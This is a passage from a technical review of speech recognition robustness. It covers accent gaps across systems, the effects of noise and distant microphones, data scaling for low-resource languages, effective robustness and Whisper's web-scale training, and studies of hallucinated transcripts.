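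*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models trained on more audio close these gaps. It covered 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, including three versions of Whisper, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen and Google's Chirp 3. In most of its eight datasets, people with different accents read set texts aloud, which limits differences in wording. None of the systems' developers had used these datasets for their own tests.

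In each dataset, Metzger and colleagues compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented readers of *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed significantly over the four years in only two datasets. In one of these, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap had started to widen again and was back at its four-year average for the newest system.

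New systems were also less predictable for minority accents. On one set of short sentences, Meta's MMS, a 2023 model for more than 1,000 languages, had a WER 65 points higher for Nkore-accented speakers than an earlier Whisper model did. Metzger and colleagues averaged the increase in WER across every pair of systems in which the newer one did worse. On those sentences, the average was 14.1 points for Nkore-accented speakers and 2.7 points for Americans. A company that replaces its speech recogniser could therefore see little change in its usual tests while some of its customers get far worse transcripts.

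The study uses the worst accent in each dataset, which makes the gap as large as possible. With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the study could miss a gradual improvement. The series also mixes systems built for different purposes. MMS, for example, was designed primarily to cover many languages. The study is therefore good evidence that a newer system isn't necessarily better for a given accent, but weaker evidence that the best available system hasn't improved. It also doesn't cover the commercial services released in 2026.

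The gaps probably persist partly because developers seldom measure them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English datasets in the technical reports for these systems, of which 12 gave some consideration to accents. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) similarly notes that the datasets in the public ranking by Srivastav and colleagues consist mostly of North American and British English. A model's average WER in that ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well it will transcribe a Nigerian speaker.

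Speakers also differ in ways other than accent, such as age. Metzger and colleagues cite older studies that found higher error rates for children and elderly people. They also report that the accent gap can be wider for unscripted speech. For some of the latest systems, it was about 10 points on simple scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted ones.

Jamaican Patois, a creole that takes most of its vocabulary from English, shows how blurred the line between a dialect and a language can be. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for a system to help Caribbean emergency dispatchers, describes work by Madden and colleagues, who built a collection of about 43 hours of Patois. Whisper's large model had a WER of 89% on it. After fine-tuning on Patois, the smaller medium model reached 30%. Madden and colleagues summarised their results in a formula, where M is the size of the model and D the amount of training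 data:

WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

The two exponents are almost equal, so doubling the data would cut WER by 17% and doubling the model's size would cut it by 16%. *TRIDENT* concludes from this small difference that more data helps more than a larger model.

### Microphones and background noise

The AMI corpus allows an unusually direct test of distance from the microphone. It consists of meetings recorded both with headsets and with microphones further away, so the speakers and their words are the same in both versions. Radford and colleagues reported these WERs in 2022:

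| Model | Headset | Distant microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 16.9% | 36.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on LibriSpeech | 37.0% | 67.6% |

Whisper made about half as many errors as wav2vec 2.0 on both the headset and distant-microphone recordings, but its WER was still twice as high on the distant ones. Some of that increase may come from overlapping speech, since a microphone in the room picks up everyone while a headset mostly picks up its wearer.

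Radford and colleagues also mixed noise into LibriSpeech recordings. With little noise, many models trained on LibriSpeech were more accurate than Whisper. With pub chatter, Whisper was more accurate than all 14 comparison models once the speech was less than ten times as powerful as the noise. Adding noise to a recording only partly imitates a real pub, where people raise their voices and lean towards each other.

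*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Meta's family of models of the same name, which covers more than 1,600 languages, on noise that was already in the recordings. Software estimated the noise in each clip. Error rates were high and varied widely for the noisiest 1% of clips. For the next 4%, a version with a language-model decoder had an average character error rate (CER) of 10% or less, and error rates changed little in cleaner clips.

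Keren and colleagues had the training data, so they could also remove one source of recordings and train the model again, which Whisper's outside testers cannot do. They started with seven collections and left out one at a time. They also trained a model only on MMS-lab, a collection made up largely of religious texts. MMS-lab covers every language in the other test collections, so no language was new to the model. The figures are average character error rates (CERs) for a CTC model with a billion parameters.

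| Test collection | Trained on all seven | Trained without the test collection | Trained on MMS-lab alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 3.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| FLEURS | 12.0% | 21.0% | 35.7% |
| Common Voice | 19.6% | 33.5% | 43.4% |

When FLEURS, a set of sentences read aloud in 102 languages, was left out of training, the error rate on it rose by 75%, even though the training data still covered all its languages. Training on several other collections instead of MMS-lab alone recovered much of the lost accuracy. Some of that benefit may come from having more data, since the experiment changed both quantity and variety. The collections also differ in speakers, microphones, subjects and spelling habits, so the results combine several kinds of shift. The error rate rose least on Multilingual LibriSpeech, perhaps because clean audiobooks resemble the read speech in other collections.

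### Languages with little training data

The squared correlation of 0.83 between Whisper's training data and its accuracy comes from a straight line that Radford and colleagues fitted to results on FLEURS, using logarithms of the hours of transcribed speech in each language and of the WER. The slope of the line meant that WER halved for every 16-fold increase in data. Since 2 is the fourth root of 16, this is the same as

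WER ≈ k × D^(−1/4)

where D is the number of hours and k is a constant. If a language with 10 hours had a WER of 80%, the formula would give 40% for a language with 160 hours, 20% for one with 2,560 hours and 10% for one with about 41,000 hours. Most of Whisper's languages had less than 1,000 hours in 2022.

The line compares different languages, so it doesn't prove that 16 times as much Swahili data would halve the WER for Swahili. The Patois formula is some evidence that it would, since it describes a single variety and has nearly the same exponent. By that formula, halving the WER would take about 13 times as much data.

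In another experiment, Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized models on subsets of Whisper's dataset, reducing the data for all languages together. Increasing the data 16-fold, from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, more than halved the average WER across languages, from 92.4% to 36.4%. If WER halved with every 16-fold increase, the full 681,070 hours would have brought it down to about 19%, but it only fell to 29.2%. Radford and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too small or trained too briefly for so much data, or that the benefit of adding data was reaching its limits.

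Whisper also did much worse on some languages than their hours of training data would suggest. The largest outliers included Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, which have their own scripts and are unrelated or only distantly related to most of the languages in the training data, so Whisper may have gained less from training on other languages. Radford and colleagues also suggest that Whisper's way of dividing text into tokens may suit these languages badly, or that their training captions may have been worse. Using WER could also make the results look worse, because Korean and Telugu often express in one long word what English expresses in several, and one wrong character makes the whole word count as an error.

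Omnilingual ASR still does worst on languages with little data. Keren and colleagues divided its languages by hours of transcribed training audio and counted those with a CER below 10% for their largest model:

| Training audio | Languages | With a CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 |

The average character error rate (CER) was 3.1% in the first group and 18.0% in the last, but hours of data alone don't determine the result. When Keren and colleagues fine-tuned models for single languages, the best CER was about 2% for Upper Sorbian, with 9.1 hours of data, and 29% for Eloyi, a Nigerian language with 7.6 hours. Upper Sorbian is a Slavic language, so a model can use what it has learned from related languages such as Polish and Czech.

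On the 81 FLEURS languages that Whisper covers, Meta's Omnilingual ASR had an average character error rate of 5.6%, against 22.6% for Whisper large-v3. That comparison favours Omnilingual ASR, which was trained on other recordings from FLEURS. On Multilingual LibriSpeech, which covers eight languages with plenty of data, Whisper was slightly ahead, at 2.0% against 2.4%.

Keren and colleagues also tested languages that were missing from the training data. They left out 32 languages and trained a CTC model on the rest, which had a CER of 26.3% on the missing ones. A second model also received ten recordings with transcripts in the new language each time it was used, and its CER was 14.4%. German was one of the languages left out, and the CTC model transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes", which is close to the sound but misspelled. A model given examples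 spelled both "was" and "nächstes" correctly. However, models designed to use examples were somewhat less accurate on several sets of languages they had trained on.

MMS-lab supplies much of the test data for the less common languages, so a language counted as having a low CER is often one where the model can transcribe more readings of the kind it trained on. Meta also commissioned new recordings of spontaneous speech, often with background noise, in languages that included 13 from the older training data. A model trained only on the older data had an average CER of 39.5% on the new recordings in those 13 languages, not far below its 47.0% for languages it had never trained on. After Keren and colleagues added new recordings to the training data, the average CER for the 13 languages fell to 11.5%. Part of that improvement probably reflects shared transcription habits, since the added training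 data and the test recordings came from the same project.

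## Effective robustness and the case for web-scale training

If one model makes fewer errors than another on unfamiliar audio, it may be more robust, or it may be better at transcribing all kinds of audio. Researchers distinguish the two by measuring effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on other datasets than expected from its score on a reference dataset. Whisper's high effective robustness in 2022 was OpenAI's main evidence for training on web captions.

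### Predicting one score from another

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defined effective robustness for models that identify objects in photographs. Suppose one model gets 80% of photographs right on the usual test and 75% on a new set, while a second gets 90% and 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

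To work out how large a fall is normal, Taori and colleagues took 78 models trained in standard ways on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet's own test set with its accuracy on other photographs. They then converted every accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line. The line gives a predicted accuracy β for any ImageNet score. The effective robustness of a model f is its actual accuracy on the new data minus that prediction:

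ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the reference dataset and acc₂ is accuracy on the new one. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. Because a lower WER is better, the equivalent for speech recognition is the predicted WER minus the actual WER.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to withstand deliberately altered images. On one set of video frames, these models were on average 6.7 points more accurate than the line predicted, but the training lowered comparable models' accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also checking relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new data when developers add a technique to a model.

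Across the 204 models tested, training on larger and more varied datasets was the only technique that helped with several kinds of natural shift, and it didn't always work. One model trained on a Google collection of 300 million images did 1.1 points better than predicted, while another trained on the same collection did 0.2 points worse.

### Whisper compared with wav2vec 2.0

Radford and colleagues used LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, as their reference dataset. They paired Whisper large-v2 with the LibriSpeech-trained model that came closest to it there, a large wav2vec 2.0 model. Both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test set. On 13 other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Whisper's WER was 55.2% lower on average, but the reduction varied, as this selection shows:

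| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large-v2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, sentences read aloud | 14.6% | 4.4% | 69.9% |
| TED-LIUM, TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% | 61.9% |
| CHiME-6, dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
| CORAAL, interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% | 54.5% |
| CallHome, phone calls | 34.8% | 17.6% | 49.4% |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
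| LibriSpeech "other", harder audiobooks | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16.1% |

The reduction was smallest on the harder LibriSpeech recordings, which resemble the audio that wav2vec 2.0 was fine-tuned on. Whisper's advantage was large on CHiME-6's dinner-party recordings and AMI's distant meeting recordings partly because wav2vec 2.0 did so badly on them. Whisper still made about one error for every four words on CHiME-6 and more than one for every three on the distant AMI recordings.

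Whisper's lead in loud pub noise is also evidence of robustness, but tests with added noise may not predict much about how a model handles other unfamiliar audio. Taori and colleagues found that image models' robustness to artificially altered images was at best weakly related to their robustness to unaltered photographs that differed from their training data.

Radford and colleagues also compared Whisper with human transcribers. On LibriSpeech, many of the specialised models matched or beat a human transcriber, but on other datasets they made about twice as many errors as the same person. Whisper's accuracy was close to the transcriber's on LibriSpeech and on the other datasets. One transcriber is a small sample, so the researchers also sent 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, to five professional services. Four used only human transcribers, and their WER was less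 than a percentage point below Whisper's. The fifth gave its transcribers software to help them, and its WER was 1.15 points below Whisper's.

Similar error rates can come from different kinds of mistakes. Radford and colleagues describe many of Whisper's remaining errors as unlike human ones, including repeated phrases and transcripts unrelated to the audio.

### The argument for broad training data

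The case for web-scale training can be set out as four claims:

1. A model trained on a single dataset learns habits of that dataset that do not help it elsewhere.
2. A model trained on many kinds of recording has to rely on features of speech that they share.
3. The web provides enough varied captioned audio to achieve this, and the benefit outweighs the harm from bad captions.
4. Whisper's zero-shot results show that the approach works on audio the model did not train on.

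Tabrej and colleagues conclude from Whisper, as others often do, that scale and diversity can replace carefully curated data. Each of the four claims has some support, but the evidence from 2022 does not fully support this conclusion.

#### Models trained on a single dataset

Radford and colleagues illustrate the first claim with an earlier image model. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet raised its accuracy there by 9.2% but did not improve its average accuracy on seven other datasets. The wav2vec 2.0 comparison suggests that the same happens in speech recognition.

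One could object that a model fine-tuned only on audiobooks is a weak baseline. Radford and colleagues tested 14 comparison models and published their results for each dataset. The averages below are calculated from those results.

| Model | Training transcripts | LibriSpeech clean | Average of 13 other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 base | LibriSpeech, 100 hours | 6.0% | 40.7% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | LibriSpeech | 3.0% | 46.3% |
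| wav2vec 2.0 large | LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 2.7% | 29.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, "robust" version | LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 2.6% | 23.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, with self-training | LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 1.8% | 23.0% |
| Whisper tiny, English-only | Web captions | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| Whisper large-v2 | Web captions | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| NVIDIA Conformer-CTC large | Several datasets | 2.1% | 12.0% |

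The table supports the claim about single datasets. None of the 12 models trained on LibriSpeech transcripts alone had an average error rate below 23.0%. Even the tiny English-only Whisper model did better than these models on other datasets, though it made three times as many errors on LibriSpeech as the best of them.

But the size of Whisper's advantage depends on which model it is compared with. The "robust" version of wav2vec 2.0 came from research on how pre-training recordings affect accuracy in new domains. It matched Whisper large-v2 on LibriSpeech about as closely as the model that Radford and colleagues chose, but Whisper's average reduction in WER would have been 44% against it instead of 55%. A line fitted to such models also gives only a rough prediction of scores on other datasets from LibriSpeech scores. The CRDNN model and the robust wav2vec 2.0 model differ by 0.4 points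 on LibriSpeech but by almost 23 points on other datasets.

NVIDIA's model is a much stronger comparison, and its average error rate was slightly lower than Whisper's. Radford and colleagues describe its training data as a mixture that includes LibriSpeech and resembles earlier mixtures of public datasets. Unlike Whisper, the model had therefore probably been trained on other recordings from several of the test collections. Whisper did better on FLEURS (4.4% against 8.2%), CHiME-6 (25.5% against 30.5%) and the distant AMI recordings (36.4% against 39.9%). It also did better on all seven collections of long recordings.

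So the 2022 results are strong evidence against training on one narrow dataset but weaker evidence that web captions are better than a broad mixture of other transcripts. The NVIDIA model also uses CTC, so a model can do well across these datasets without a decoder like Whisper's. Radford and colleagues suspected that Whisper's robustness came partly from its strong decoder, but did not test this.

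#### Evidence from earlier mixtures

Three earlier studies support the claim that varied training data helps with new kinds of audio. Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training*, trained models at Google on up to 162,000 hours of English, including 117,000 hours from YouTube. They then tested them on telephone conversations, a type of recording that was not in the training data:

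| Training data | Hours | WER on telephone conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Voice search and dictation | 34,000 | 31.4% |
| Call centres | 1,000 | 27.8% |
| YouTube | 117,000 | 24.2% |
| All sources | 162,000 | 20.9% |

The mixture did best, but similarity to the test recordings mattered as well as quantity. A thousand hours of call-centre audio, which sounds more like those recordings, was more useful than 34,000 hours of voice search and dictation. A model trained on 700 hours of the telephone conversations themselves had a WER of 13.5%, well below the mixture's. Narayanan and colleagues matched it by fine-tuning the mixed model on just 10 hours of those conversations, which gave 13.2%.

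Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, trained the same CTC design on each of five public datasets and on all five together. On CHiME-6, which none of the models had trained on, the model trained only on audiobooks had a WER of 79.6%, and the joint model had a WER of 56.9%. Adding artificial noise and echo to the joint model's training lowered its WER to 51.7%. The joint model was also at least as accurate as the single-dataset models on most of their own test sets, so training on varied data did little harm to its accuracy on familiar audio.

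*SpeechStew* (Chan, Park and colleagues, 2021) mixed seven public datasets totalling about 5,140 hours. Without training on CHiME-6, its smaller model had a WER of 57.2% on that dataset, compared with 66.7% for a model of the same design trained only on CHiME-6's 40 hours. A larger SpeechStew model had a WER of 53.7%, which fell to 38.9% after fine-tuning on CHiME-6.

These figures are not comparable with Whisper's 25.5% on CHiME-6, because Radford and colleagues used recordings from microphones that the guests wore, while the earlier studies used microphones placed around the room.

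These studies show that varied training data helped before anyone trained on 680,000 hours of web captions, and that a small amount of audio from the intended setting can help more than a very large general collection. On the distant AMI recordings, for example, Chan and colleagues' model had a word error rate of 21.7% with AMI in its training data, compared with 36.4% for Whisper zero-shot. Some of this gap may come from differences in scoring.

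#### How much the quantity of data matters

When Radford and colleagues trained models on subsets of Whisper's data, they also measured the average WER over 12 English datasets. The last column shows how much each doubling of the data reduced the WER. For the final step, which covers more than three doublings, it gives the average per doubling.

| Hours, all languages | English WER | Reduction per doubling |
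|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 36% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 27% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 15% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 11% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 3% |

More data always helped, but 54,486 hours were enough for most of the improvement in English recognition. About two-thirds of Whisper's data was English speech, so a subset of that size would contain roughly 35,000 hours of it. The last twelvefold increase in data lowered the English WER by only one point. It helped more with less common languages and with translation into English, where the BLEU score rose from 19.2 to 24.8.

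Radford and colleagues suggest that English accuracy may have been approaching human level. Whether or not they are right, the experiment gives little reason to think that English recognition needs hundreds of thousands of hours of captioned audio.

The subsets came from the same varied collection, so this experiment reduced the quantity of data but left the mix of sources much the same. The results fit the idea that variety matters more than quantity for English, but the experiment didn't test variety directly. A direct test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained on, say, 50,000 hours from one type of source and the other on 50,000 hours from many, with transcripts of similar quality.

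#### Whether the tests were fair

The last claim depends on the test recordings being new to Whisper and on fair scoring. Radford and colleagues report removing overlaps with Whisper's training data only for TED-LIUM. Recordings in some of the other test sets, such as speeches from the European Parliament, could easily have been online with captions. But overlap probably doesn't explain most of Whisper's advantage, because its WER on TED-LIUM was 61.9% below that of wav2vec 2.0, a larger reduction than its average.

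OpenAI also developed its text normaliser while looking at Whisper's output. To see whether this favoured Whisper, Radford and colleagues rescored the results with a normaliser from Koenecke and colleagues' racial disparities project. The two normalisers had similar effects on most datasets. But on CallHome, Switchboard (also phone calls) and the *Wall Street Journal* dataset of read news, OpenAI's normaliser lowered Whisper's WER significantly more than the other models'. It treats "you're" and "you are" as the same, for instance, and converts "sixty-eight million dollars" to "$68 million".

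This doesn't change the overall result. Whisper's advantage on those three datasets was below average, so excluding them raises its average reduction in WER from 55% to 57%. But the normaliser also deletes anything in square brackets or parentheses, so if Whisper adds a caption such as "[music]" to a transcript, it doesn't count as an error.

A more serious gap is that all 13 test sets consist of speech. A model could transcribe them all well and still produce sentences from a recording of nothing but a humming fridge, so the averages are evidence of robustness to different speakers, microphones and subjects, but not to audio without speech.

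### Newer models on unfamiliar audio

NVIDIA's Canary was an early challenge to the idea that robust models need data on Whisper's scale. In *Less is More*, Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024) trained it on 86,000 hours of speech, compared with 5 million for Whisper large-v3. Canary's average word error rate on seven English test sets was 6.50%, compared with 7.16% for Whisper.

Two of the seven test sets came from LibriSpeech, which was also in Canary's training data. Without those two, the average error rates are 8.2% for Canary and 8.8% for Whisper. Canary did better on AMI meetings (13.53% against 16.01%), Whisper did better on a set of company earnings calls (11.30% against 12.05%), and they were nearly equal on GigaSpeech, another English dataset.

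Canary shows that a model can match Whisper with far less data, but it doesn't show that web captions are unnecessary, because Puvvada and colleagues included 12,000 hours of the People's Speech, which consists of existing subtitles. They also used about 50,000 hours of NVIDIA's own recordings, which outsiders can't inspect, and a different encoder from Whisper's. Whisper large-v3 wasn't trained purely on captions either, since an earlier Whisper model transcribed about four-fifths of its training audio.

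Public test sets have also become less reliable for comparing models. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* that the highest-scoring open models sometimes reproduce mistakes in a benchmark's reference transcripts, even where the audio contradicts them. A newer model's lead over Whisper on such a benchmark may therefore overstate its lead on other audio.

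New, unpublished recordings avoid much of this problem. For *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people reading English sentences in a room without echoes, then simulated how each sentence would sound in 14 furnished rooms with background noise. Because the speakers and sentences stayed the same, differences between conditions come mainly from the acoustics. They scored 24 open systems of all the main designs and reported the WERs below for the leading 15. The table gives the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels (dB). The speech is ten times as powerful as the noise at 10 dB and equally powerful at 0 dB.

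| Condition | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no echo or added noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Furnished room, SNR of at least 14 dB | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Furnished room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Furnished room, SNR of at most 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The systems were within 1.6 points of each other on clean speech but almost 29 points apart in the noisiest rooms, where even the best made more than one error for every four words. They must therefore differ greatly in effective robustness. The simulation seems realistic enough for this purpose. When Saini and colleagues compared acoustics for one office, the average WER was 27.7% with simulated acoustics and 29.0% with measured ones. They report the spread instead of ranking the systems by name, so we can't tell from their results which kind of training data works best.

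Tests that do name the models often favour newer ones over Whisper, though not consistently. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of people whispering in Mandarin, gives these character error rates in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026):

| Model | Normal speech | Whispered speech |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.95% | 18.93% |
| Fun-ASR | 0.72% | 19.50% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.64% | 3.79% |
| Seed-ASR | 0.65% | 1.58% |

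Fun-ASR, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR were almost equally accurate on normal speech, but Fun-ASR made 12 times as many errors as Seed-ASR on whispered speech. Fun-ASR's large advantage over Whisper on normal speech also disappeared when the speech was whispered.

Qwen3-ASR's 1.7B version was the most robust model overall in *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), which tested British accents with echo, noise, phone-quality sound and overlapping speech. Whisper turbo had the steepest drop in any one condition. The study suggests that a smaller NVIDIA streaming model did worse partly because its pre-training audio was less varied, but it did not retrain the model to test this. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) also puts Qwen3-ASR ahead of Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 2.5 Pro on accented English, but these results carry less weight because they come from the developer's private test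 sets.

A model that does well on one type of unfamiliar audio may do badly on another. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested seven systems, including Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro, on changes in acoustic conditions, speakers and language content. Each system did well on some tests and very badly on others. A single average score can therefore mislead someone who needs a model for a particular setting.

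Whisper also still outperforms some newer models on certain tests. On the silence and very short clips in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, Whisper large-v3 had an average error score of 33.8, compared with 40.9 for Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 and 41.2 for Canary-Qwen, both from NVIDIA. However, Parakeet is more accurate than Whisper in the public ranking by Srivastav and colleagues, where all the test recordings contain speech.

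Newer models trained on other mixtures of data can thus match or beat Whisper on much unfamiliar audio, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training data, because the models also differ in size, design and training method, and many developers disclose little about their recordings. OLMoASR has Whisper's design but was trained only on web transcripts, so its results don't show whether the same model would be more robust with human or machine-made ones.

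## Transcripts of words nobody spoke

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) confirmed 187 cases in which OpenAI's Whisper transcribed words nobody had spoken. The researchers describe the study as the first large outside evaluation of Whisper's transcripts. In one case, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The researchers sent the recording to OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper in April and May 2023, and both transcripts began "Take the bread and add butter". The April transcript then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the May one added a fifteen-word instruction to dip two or three sticks in egg wash.

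The opening sentence alone has a WER of 33%. The nine words added in April raise it to 11/6, or 183%, and the fifteen added in May raise it to 17/6, or 283%. In a clip this short, WER makes it clear that something went wrong but doesn't identify the kind of error. The April score would be the same if the model had instead written "butter" nine more times.

### How invented text differs from other errors

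A hallucinated transcript is output text with no basis in the audio, meaning it is not a correct transcription, a misrecognition or a translation of any speech in the recording. All the outputs below except the last are invented for illustration.

| Output | Kind of error | Link to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the bread and peanut batter | Mishearing | "Batter" sounds like "butter" |
| Pick the bread | Omission | The speaker said these words and three more |
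| Pick the bread and peanut butter and peanut butter and peanut butter | Looping | The speaker said the repeated phrase once |
| Toma el pan y la mantequilla de cacahuete | Wrong language | The meaning is the same |
| Pick the bread (for "um, pick the, the bread") | Over-tidied speech | Only a filler and a repeated word are missing |
| In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter | Hallucinated transcript | None |

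Readers can often correct a misheard word. As Koenecke and colleagues point out, anyone who reads "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins". Readers can't tell from the sentence about the mixing bowl that anything is wrong, because it makes sense and fits the subject.

Whether tidying is an error depends on what the transcript is for. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, recorded a colleague reading 106 messages aloud. They scored transcripts against the script, which is what a person dictating a message wants to send, and also prepared a record of what he said. The script and the record differed by 4.2% of the words. Against the script, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had a WER of 6.9% by default and 3.9% with a setting that removes fillers and false starts and tidies the formatting.

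People who stutter may want a transcript that keeps their repetitions. Sridhar and Wu argue in *J-j-j-just Stutter* (2025) that a verbatim transcript gives these speakers control over how a text represents their speech, and that speech therapists need one to study it. For one clip, Whisper large-v2 produced "So, j-j-j-j-j-just", while the newer large-v3 produced "so just".

### Borderline outputs

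Researchers disagree about whether to define hallucinations by comparing the text with the sound of the audio or with its meaning. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of hallucinations that people labelled by ear, defines a hallucination as text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. Taken literally, this definition makes the Spanish sentence in the table a hallucination, although it is a correct translation.

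Atwany and colleagues define hallucination by meaning. They count invented content and significant changes to what the speaker meant, but exclude omissions. These rules conflict when a speaker says "don't add the butter" and the transcript reads "add the butter". The transcript contradicts the speaker, but the model only left out a word. Calling this an omission is more useful, since every word in the transcript is in the audio. A missing "don't" can still do more harm than an invented "thank you".

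Output in the wrong language can be accurate or invented. When Koenecke and colleagues set Whisper to English, it sometimes wrote other languages anyway. One Ukrainian transcript accurately recorded what the speaker had said, while a Chinese one repeated a phrase several times and ended with "thanks for watching". The researchers excluded all such output from their count because they lacked the resources to check it.

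Papers also disagree about how to classify looping. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, treat it as a separate error called oscillation. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, count it as a hallucination. The labels in *HALAS* distinguish loops of a phrase the speaker said from loops of an invented one, which seems the clearest solution. Some repetition is inexact, and adds words nobody said without adding false information. For example, after a speaker described Cinderella arriving at the ball, Whisper added a sentence saying again, in slightly different words, that she turned up in her prettiest dress.

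Hallucinations are hardest to identify when the speech is unclear. Sridhar and Wu count "aircraft handguns", transcribed from "aircraft hummin", as a hallucination, but it may be a phonetic error, since "handguns" begins much like "hummin". The arbitrators for *HALAS* marked 14% of the examples as inaudible, which means nobody can tell whether the text in those examples matches the speech.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using recordings without speech, where any transcribed words are wrong. Even then, a model that writes "meow" for a cat has responded to a real sound. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. Output with only punctuation is also an error, but it contains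 no invented words.

The idea is still workable despite these cases. In *HALAS*, two people independently labelled each clip, and their initial agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Interviews with and without aphasia

Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. The interviewees described pictures, retold fairy tales and talked about their lives. The researchers used nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people and cut it into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each. They sent every clip to OpenAI's service twice, in April and May 2023, with the language set to English and all other settings at their defaults.

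Whisper tends to invent different text each time it transcribes a clip. The researchers used this to find inventions without comparing every transcript by hand. A program picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and where Whisper had written more than the speaker said. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed hallucinated text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Some of these clips failed in only one run, so they produced 312 faulty transcripts, about 1.2% of all transcripts from the two runs.

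They judged 38% of the 312 transcripts to contain at least one of three kinds of harmful content:

| Content | Share of the 312 transcripts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes | 19% | A "blood-soaked stroller" in a story about rescuing a cat |
| False associations | 13% | Made-up names, relatives and illnesses |
| False authority | 8% | Thanking viewers, or directing them to a website |

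These figures describe what the text contained, and the study didn't measure whether any of it hurt anyone. The text counted as harmful varies in seriousness, from "Thank you for watching!" after a fairy tale to an invented killing. The other 62% was also inaccurate, but the researchers considered it more likely to confuse readers than to harm them directly.

Hallucinated text appeared in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, gender, race and education (1.8% versus 1.2%).

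People with aphasia often pause to find words. On average, their clips had no voice for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues estimated the effect of pauses with a regression that also accounted for the speaker's background and the number of words. In this regression, a clip with no voice for 41% of its length has about 28% higher odds of hallucinated text than one with no voice for 15%. They estimated that aphasia itself raised the odds by another 44%, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Pauses are therefore probably part of the explanation, though the study didn't test this by adding or removing them.

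#### Why 1.4% is probably too low

Koenecke and colleagues say their count is probably too low, because their method ignores a clip if Whisper invents the same text both times. The method is especially likely to miss "Thank you for watching" because Whisper writes it so often. It also misses an invented phrase that replaces real speech without lengthening the transcript, and the count leaves out all invented text in other languages.

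Comparing two runs to find invented text works only if the software can produce different transcripts of the same audio. With settings that remove all randomness, Whisper's open weights produce the same transcript every time, so two runs will agree however much of the text is invented.

#### The update of late 2023

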